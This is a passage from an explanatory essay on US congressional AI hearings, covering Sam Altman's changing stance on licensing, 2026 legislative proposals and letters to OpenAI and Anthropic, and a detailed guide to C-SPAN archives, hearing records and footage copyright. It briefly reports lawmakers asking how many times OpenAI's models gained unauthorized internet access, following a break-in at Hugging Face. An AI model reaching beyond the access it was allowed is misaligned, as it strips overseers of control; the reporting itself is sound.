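Altman gave his reasons mostly through a story about learning to program as a boy in St. Louis during the internet boom. He believed that neither the internet nor the AI revolution could have begun outside America, and that policy should let that happen again. He told the senators he was departing from his script, so anyone who read only his written testimony would miss this. Just before he spoke, the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, had credited light regulation in the 1990s for America's lead over Europe in technology. Several senators in 2023 had drawn the opposite lesson from the same history.

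On Altman's own earlier reasoning, the case for licenses should have become stronger as AI improved, but he no longer made it. A defender could still call his two positions compatible, because in 2023 he wanted licenses only for the most capable models, and in 2025 he was rejecting a broader requirement. By then, Donald Trump had returned to the presidency promising to remove barriers to AI, and Cruz was planning a bill to do so.

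Critics see the change in Altman's position as strategic. Harris had told the Senate eight months earlier to expect companies to support regulation in general but resist specific rules. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reports a related criticism from September 2026, when experts and former government evaluators said that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The recordings can establish that Altman's position changed, but not whether he changed his mind or adjusted his message for a different audience.

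In June 2026 Altman urged lawmakers to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement for government approval before a model's release (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). By September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety requirements (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). A law could satisfy both positions by requiring companies to run tests without letting the government block models that fail. The license Altman proposed in 2023 would have given the government the power to block them.

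### Proposals and unanswered questions in 2026

Congress had not passed a licensing law by early December 2026. Blumenthal told the witnesses in 2024 that a bill based on the framework would be ready "very, very shortly". Two years later he was promoting his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits. Audits are closer to what Toner and Saunders had asked for, but in September 2026 the bill was still a proposal.

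Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It had probably not passed by August 2026, when a group of House Democrats complained that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. In mid-September, members of both parties on the Senate Commerce Committee were negotiating over AI rules, and OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. But Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found little agreement in Congress as a whole.

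The Democrats made their complaint in a letter to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, on August 10, 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and other security incidents. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 18 members in sending it, according to the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked for a hearing where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions in public and under oath, and where independent experts would also testify.

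They could only ask, because members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or compel a witness to attend; the decision lay with Johnson and the Republican committee chairs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Johnson had promised in March to "regulate only where we must" (Office of the Speaker of the House, 2026). He had met Altman in June and called the meeting productive. On the day of the letter, there was no sign that he would agree.

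Casar and other Democrats also sent written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI answered on August 31. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because the company had not released its logs or said how many times its models had gained unauthorized access to the internet. Anthropic had not fully answered most of its questions, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Casar could only write again, and he gave OpenAI until September 15. At a hearing, a member can repeat a question until the witness answers or visibly declines to, as Hawley did with Amodei over Google's investment.

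Senators from both parties also sent OpenAI separate letters about the break-in, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Blumenthal's letter had seven questions, including when OpenAI had told its own safety committee. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Sanders arranged a briefing for September 16 with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark and with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. The briefing was open to senators of both parties but closed to the public.

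## Finding, checking and reusing the testimony

A researcher could start with the C-SPAN Video Library to find out how often people have raised "existential risk" in congressional hearings, but the result depends heavily on the type of search. Purdue University's *How To Guide for C-SPAN Archives*, which is undated but uses examples from 2020, advises scholars against using the general search because it gives only a broad overview. Tabs above the results offer narrower searches.

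The "Videos" tab looks for the phrase in program titles and descriptions. It would probably miss the July 25, 2023 hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", because a short description cannot list everything people say in more than two hours. Yet *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised the participants for their "substantive discussion of existential risks". The "Clips" tab has the same weakness because it also relies on the original program's title and description.

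The "Mentions" tab searches the caption text and finds far more, but only where the speaker used the search terms. In May 2023 Blumenthal quoted Altman on the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity", which expresses the same idea without using the phrase. A careful researcher would also try "existential threat", "extinction" and the plural "risks".

Caption errors can make searches miss other passages. Captioners are likely to get "existential risk" right because both words are in the dictionary, but product names are harder. Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies at Senate artificial intelligence hearing*, a machine-made summary of an online video, calls OpenAI's image generator "Dally" instead of DALL-E. C-SPAN's captions are separate but could contain the same mistake. A search for "DALL-E" may also miss the official text, because the online version of the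 Senate Judiciary Committee's published record has "DALLE", without the hyphen.

Researchers can avoid these errors by searching for people instead of words. The "People" tab leads to a page for each speaker that lists all of that person's programs. A researcher can open every hearing at which Altman, Amodei or Bengio testified and look through the text. This takes longer, but it does not depend on the captioner having heard one phrase correctly.

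Users with a free account can also export search results as a spreadsheet file, with a link to each video and searchable transcript text, once they switch on the option in their account settings. The file contains only the results on the screen, so it is easy to leave some out without noticing. In an example from Purdue University, a search finds 436 results but shows 20, so the user has to expand the list five times before exporting it. Researchers can also ask C-SPAN for access to an interface that lets their own software search the library.

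A count of "existential risk" made this way could rise simply because Congress held more AI hearings, so the researcher should divide it by the number of hearings or hours. Someone also has to read the passages, because the search finds senators who dismiss existential risk as well as witnesses who warn of it.

Researchers can also use video to measure how people move. In *Using Motion Detection to Measure Social Polarization in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2021), the political scientist Bryce Dietrich used software to measure movement in C-SPAN's footage of the House floor after votes. He found that Democrats and Republicans had become less likely to physically cross the aisle. No comparable study of the AI hearings appears to exist, and the method would be hard to apply to them because witnesses and senators stay in their seats.

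### Clips, downloads and citations

Users can cut a clip of a passage by choosing start and end times, then share its web address. According to Purdue University, clips on the website can start or stop three to six seconds away from the chosen times. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, that is roughly 8 to 15 words, enough to lose "I do not think that" from the start of an answer. It is safer to begin the clip a sentence early and play it back after saving.

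Users have 15 minutes after saving to correct a clip. C-SPAN notes that editing can shorten an existing clip but not extend it past its original start or end, which is another reason to start with a generous selection. Users also title their own clips, so a title may reflect the user's opinion of the testimony.

The download limits on C-SPAN's website match those in the Purdue guide. Account holders can download four full hearings or floor sessions a month, each up to four hours long. They can also download any number of clips from hearings, up to five minutes each. Senators had seven minutes each for questions in May 2023, so one senator's full round takes two clips. The July hearing fits easily within the four-hour limit.

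Purdue University gives sample citations for C-SPAN videos in several academic styles. All include the date of the event, the title and the web address, and some add the length of the video. None includes the time in the video when the quoted words occur. A reader needs that time to check a quotation from a long hearing, so it is worth adding. Citing the full program as well as the clip lets the reader see what came before and after.

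### Four records of the same hearing

Caption text is good for finding a passage but too unreliable to quote. A major hearing usually leaves four better records: C-SPAN's video, the committee's own webcast, a press transcript and the published hearing record.

Senate committees stream their public hearings on their websites and keep the recordings there. Since 2024 the webcasts have also been on Congress.gov, according to *How to Find Committee Hearings*, a Senate guide. Senate rules require a committee to post either a recording or a transcript online within 21 business days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains. A committee that posts the video therefore does not have to post a transcript.

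The committee must keep that recording or transcript online until the end of the next Congress. The 2023 and 2024 hearings took place in the 118th Congress, so the requirement for them ends with the 119th, in early January 2027. Committees may leave their recordings up longer, but C-SPAN's copies will be more important as a backup after that date.

Press transcripts are the first complete text available. Hendrix published a transcript of the May 2023 hearing the same day, the July hearing four days later, and the September 2024 hearing the next day. He called the first a "rush transcript" and told readers to check quotations against the video.

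Hendrix had good reason for the warning, although the opening of his text of Blumenthal's cloned voice matches the official record except for punctuation. The July transcript was "lightly edited", and Hendrix again referred readers to the video.

Published hearing records take much longer. Most appear between two months and two years after the hearing, according to *Congressional Hearings*, a guide from GovInfo, the government's publishing service. Written questions to witnesses are one cause of the delay. The Judiciary Committee explained on an older version of its website that it sends a transcript to print only after the witnesses have answered these questions.

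The published record contains much more than the video. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's volume for May 2023, the spoken hearing takes up the first 56 of nearly 1,500 pages. A single report submitted by an outside group fills more than 1,200 of the rest. The volume also has Altman's written answers to questions from Senator Thom Tillis, who is not on the list of senators present, so someone who only watched the video would not know that Tillis had questioned him.

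| Record | What it offers | When it appears | Value for an exact quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SPAN video | Voices and gestures, with word search and a speaker index | Often live, then online | Best evidence of what someone said aloud |
| Committee webcast | The same, usually without the search tools; includes hearings C-SPAN did not cover | Live; a recording or transcript is due within 21 business days | As good as C-SPAN's if the sound is clear |
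| Press transcript | Complete text that is easy to read and search | Within four days for the three main hearings | Good for finding a passage, but needs checking |
| Published hearing record | Official transcript, written testimony, later answers and submissions | Usually two months to two years; sometimes never | Standard text to cite, and the main source for written answers |

The recording should settle any disagreement about what was said. The official transcript of the May 2023 hearing seems close to verbatim, since it includes Blumenthal mistakenly dating part of Altman's career to "1914" before correcting himself. But transcribers make mistakes, and GovInfo has separate correction files for some hearings.

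Official printed records can also include words that nobody spoke. Browning gave the example of a speech in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of floor proceedings, in which Barack Obama, then a senator, opposed raising the federal debt limit. Obama never delivered the speech, so there is no video of it. Hearing records carry a similar risk because they include written testimony. The May 2023 volume separates spoken from written testimony, with a note after each opening statement that the prepared text appears elsewhere. A writer who quotes the prepared text should say that the witness "wrote" the words.

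### Which AI hearings have a published record

The Judiciary Committee has published records of its subcommittee's hearings of May 16, July 25 and September 12, 2023. The July volume was online by April 9, 2024, less than nine months after the hearing, according to East Carolina University's library catalog. The catalog entry gives the hearing date as July 15, so a search by the correct date could miss it. A Commerce subcommittee also held an AI hearing on September 12, 2023, but the committee did not publish the record until January 2025 or later (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

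The 2024 hearing of former insiders does not appear to have a published record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for it links only to the four witnesses' written testimony, whereas the committee's page for the July 2023 hearing also links to the published volume. Other AI hearings from 2024 do have published records, including the Senate HELP Committee's hearing on workers, held eight days after the insiders testified (*Reading the Room*, 2025), and the Senate Commerce Committee's July 2024 hearing (*The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*).

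Committees decide whether to publish their hearings, and some never appear in print, according to ProQuest's *Committee Hearings*. Unpublished transcripts go to the National Archives, which can release those from the Senate after 20 years. If the committee doesn't publish this hearing, the official transcript of Saunders's and Toner's testimony could stay closed until 2044. Until then, anyone quoting them has to rely on the video, with Hendrix's transcript as a guide. Neither would include any answers the witnesses gave to later written questions.

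### Who may reuse the footage

The House and Senate run the cameras in their chambers, so video of floor proceedings is government work and in the public domain. C-SPAN sends its own cameras to committee hearings and claims copyright in the recordings. Its claim covers the audio and video, not the testimony, so a writer does not need C-SPAN's permission to quote Altman in print.

This distinction caused a dispute in early 2007. House Republicans accused Nancy Pelosi, the new Speaker, of breaching C-SPAN's copyright by posting footage on her blog. They withdrew the accusation when they learned that the footage came from the House floor. But another clip showed Pelosi testifying at a committee hearing that C-SPAN had filmed, and the network asked her office to take it down.

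Carl Malamud, a campaigner for free access to government information, argued that hearings are public business and that a nonprofit should let citizens reuse its recordings of them. C-SPAN replied that it needed revenue to keep camera crews at hearings. On March 7, 2007, it partly relented and began to let people copy, share and post its coverage of Congress and federal agencies for non-commercial purposes if they credited C-SPAN, as Roll Call's *Network News* (2007) reported. The change covered about half of C-SPAN's programming and applied to past recordings too. The earlier policy had forbidden embedding and downloading, according to Next TV's *C-SPAN Loosens Copyright for Some Content Online*.

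C-SPAN attributed its new copyright policy to growing demand from bloggers, video sharers and "citizen journalists", according to the announcement quoted in Zick's *C-SPAN's New Copyright Policy*. Librarians welcomed the wider access but objected to the control C-SPAN kept, as the title of Free Government Information's *C-SPAN provides more access, but wants to retain control* indicates.

The terms in C-SPAN's *Copyright & Licensing* affect three typical users differently:

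- An individual can post the July 2023 hearing on a non-commercial public website without asking. Keeping the C-SPAN logo on the screen is sufficient attribution.
- A nonprofit organization needs a license to post the same video, at $100 per program per year. The license covers one web address and allows streaming but not downloading. Posting all three main hearings would cost $300 a year.
- A documentary maker needs a license whether or not the film credits C-SPAN, and has to apply through an online form. The terms do not give a standard price.

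The terms are confusing for nonprofits because they first say that non-commercial posting generally needs no license, then require organizations to get one. An apparently earlier version of C-SPAN's *Copyright & Licensing* has a similar conflict over hearings. It also states that floor video is in the public domain, a passage missing from the other version. Both versions are undated copies on websites other than C-SPAN's, so anyone planning to publish footage should confirm the current terms through the licensing page and request form listed in C-SPAN's *Contact Us*.

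C-SPAN's argument about revenue has become stronger as its cable income has fallen, but the $100 fee can add very little. Selling a thousand such licenses a year would bring in $100,000, about 0.2 percent of the network's 2023 revenue. Licenses for films and broadcasts may be worth more. Browning reported in 2014 that sales of short, high-quality segments to media companies and documentary producers were growing rapidly.

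The restriction on commercial use also keeps hearing footage out of some free collections. Wikimedia Commons accepts C-SPAN's video of the House and Senate floors under *Template:PD-CSPAN* but excludes its video of hearings, because Commons takes only material that people can reuse commercially.

Anyone can link to a clip on C-SPAN's site without a license. US law also permits some unlicensed copying as fair use, for purposes such as criticism and news reporting, but it doesn't specify how many seconds are safe to copy. A documentary maker could instead use the committee's webcast, since works that federal employees make as part of their jobs have no US copyright. The filmmaker should first check that committee staff shot the video, because a webcast could include footage from someone else's cameras.

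### Hearings and meetings missing from the archive

C-SPAN's editorial team decides which events the network covers, so a hearing may have taken place even if it is not in the Video Library. Committees can compete for attention on a single day, as they did with two AI hearings on September 12, 2023. A researcher compiling a complete list should start with the committees' own schedules and then look for each hearing in the archive.

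Some of the most prominent discussions of AI in Congress took place outside hearings. The day after those two hearings, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted the first of his AI Insight Forums, as Miller (2023) noted in Tech Policy Press. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among the guests. Schumer held nine forums that autumn and closed the first to the press and public, so C-SPAN could not record the discussion. Participants submitted written statements, but these do not include their answers to questions or their replies to one another.

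Schumer told reporters after the first forum that he had asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and that all of them had raised their hands. Because the forum wasn't televised, the public can't count the hands or see whether anyone hesitated, as they could with a televised hearing, and has to rely on the accounts of people who were in the room.
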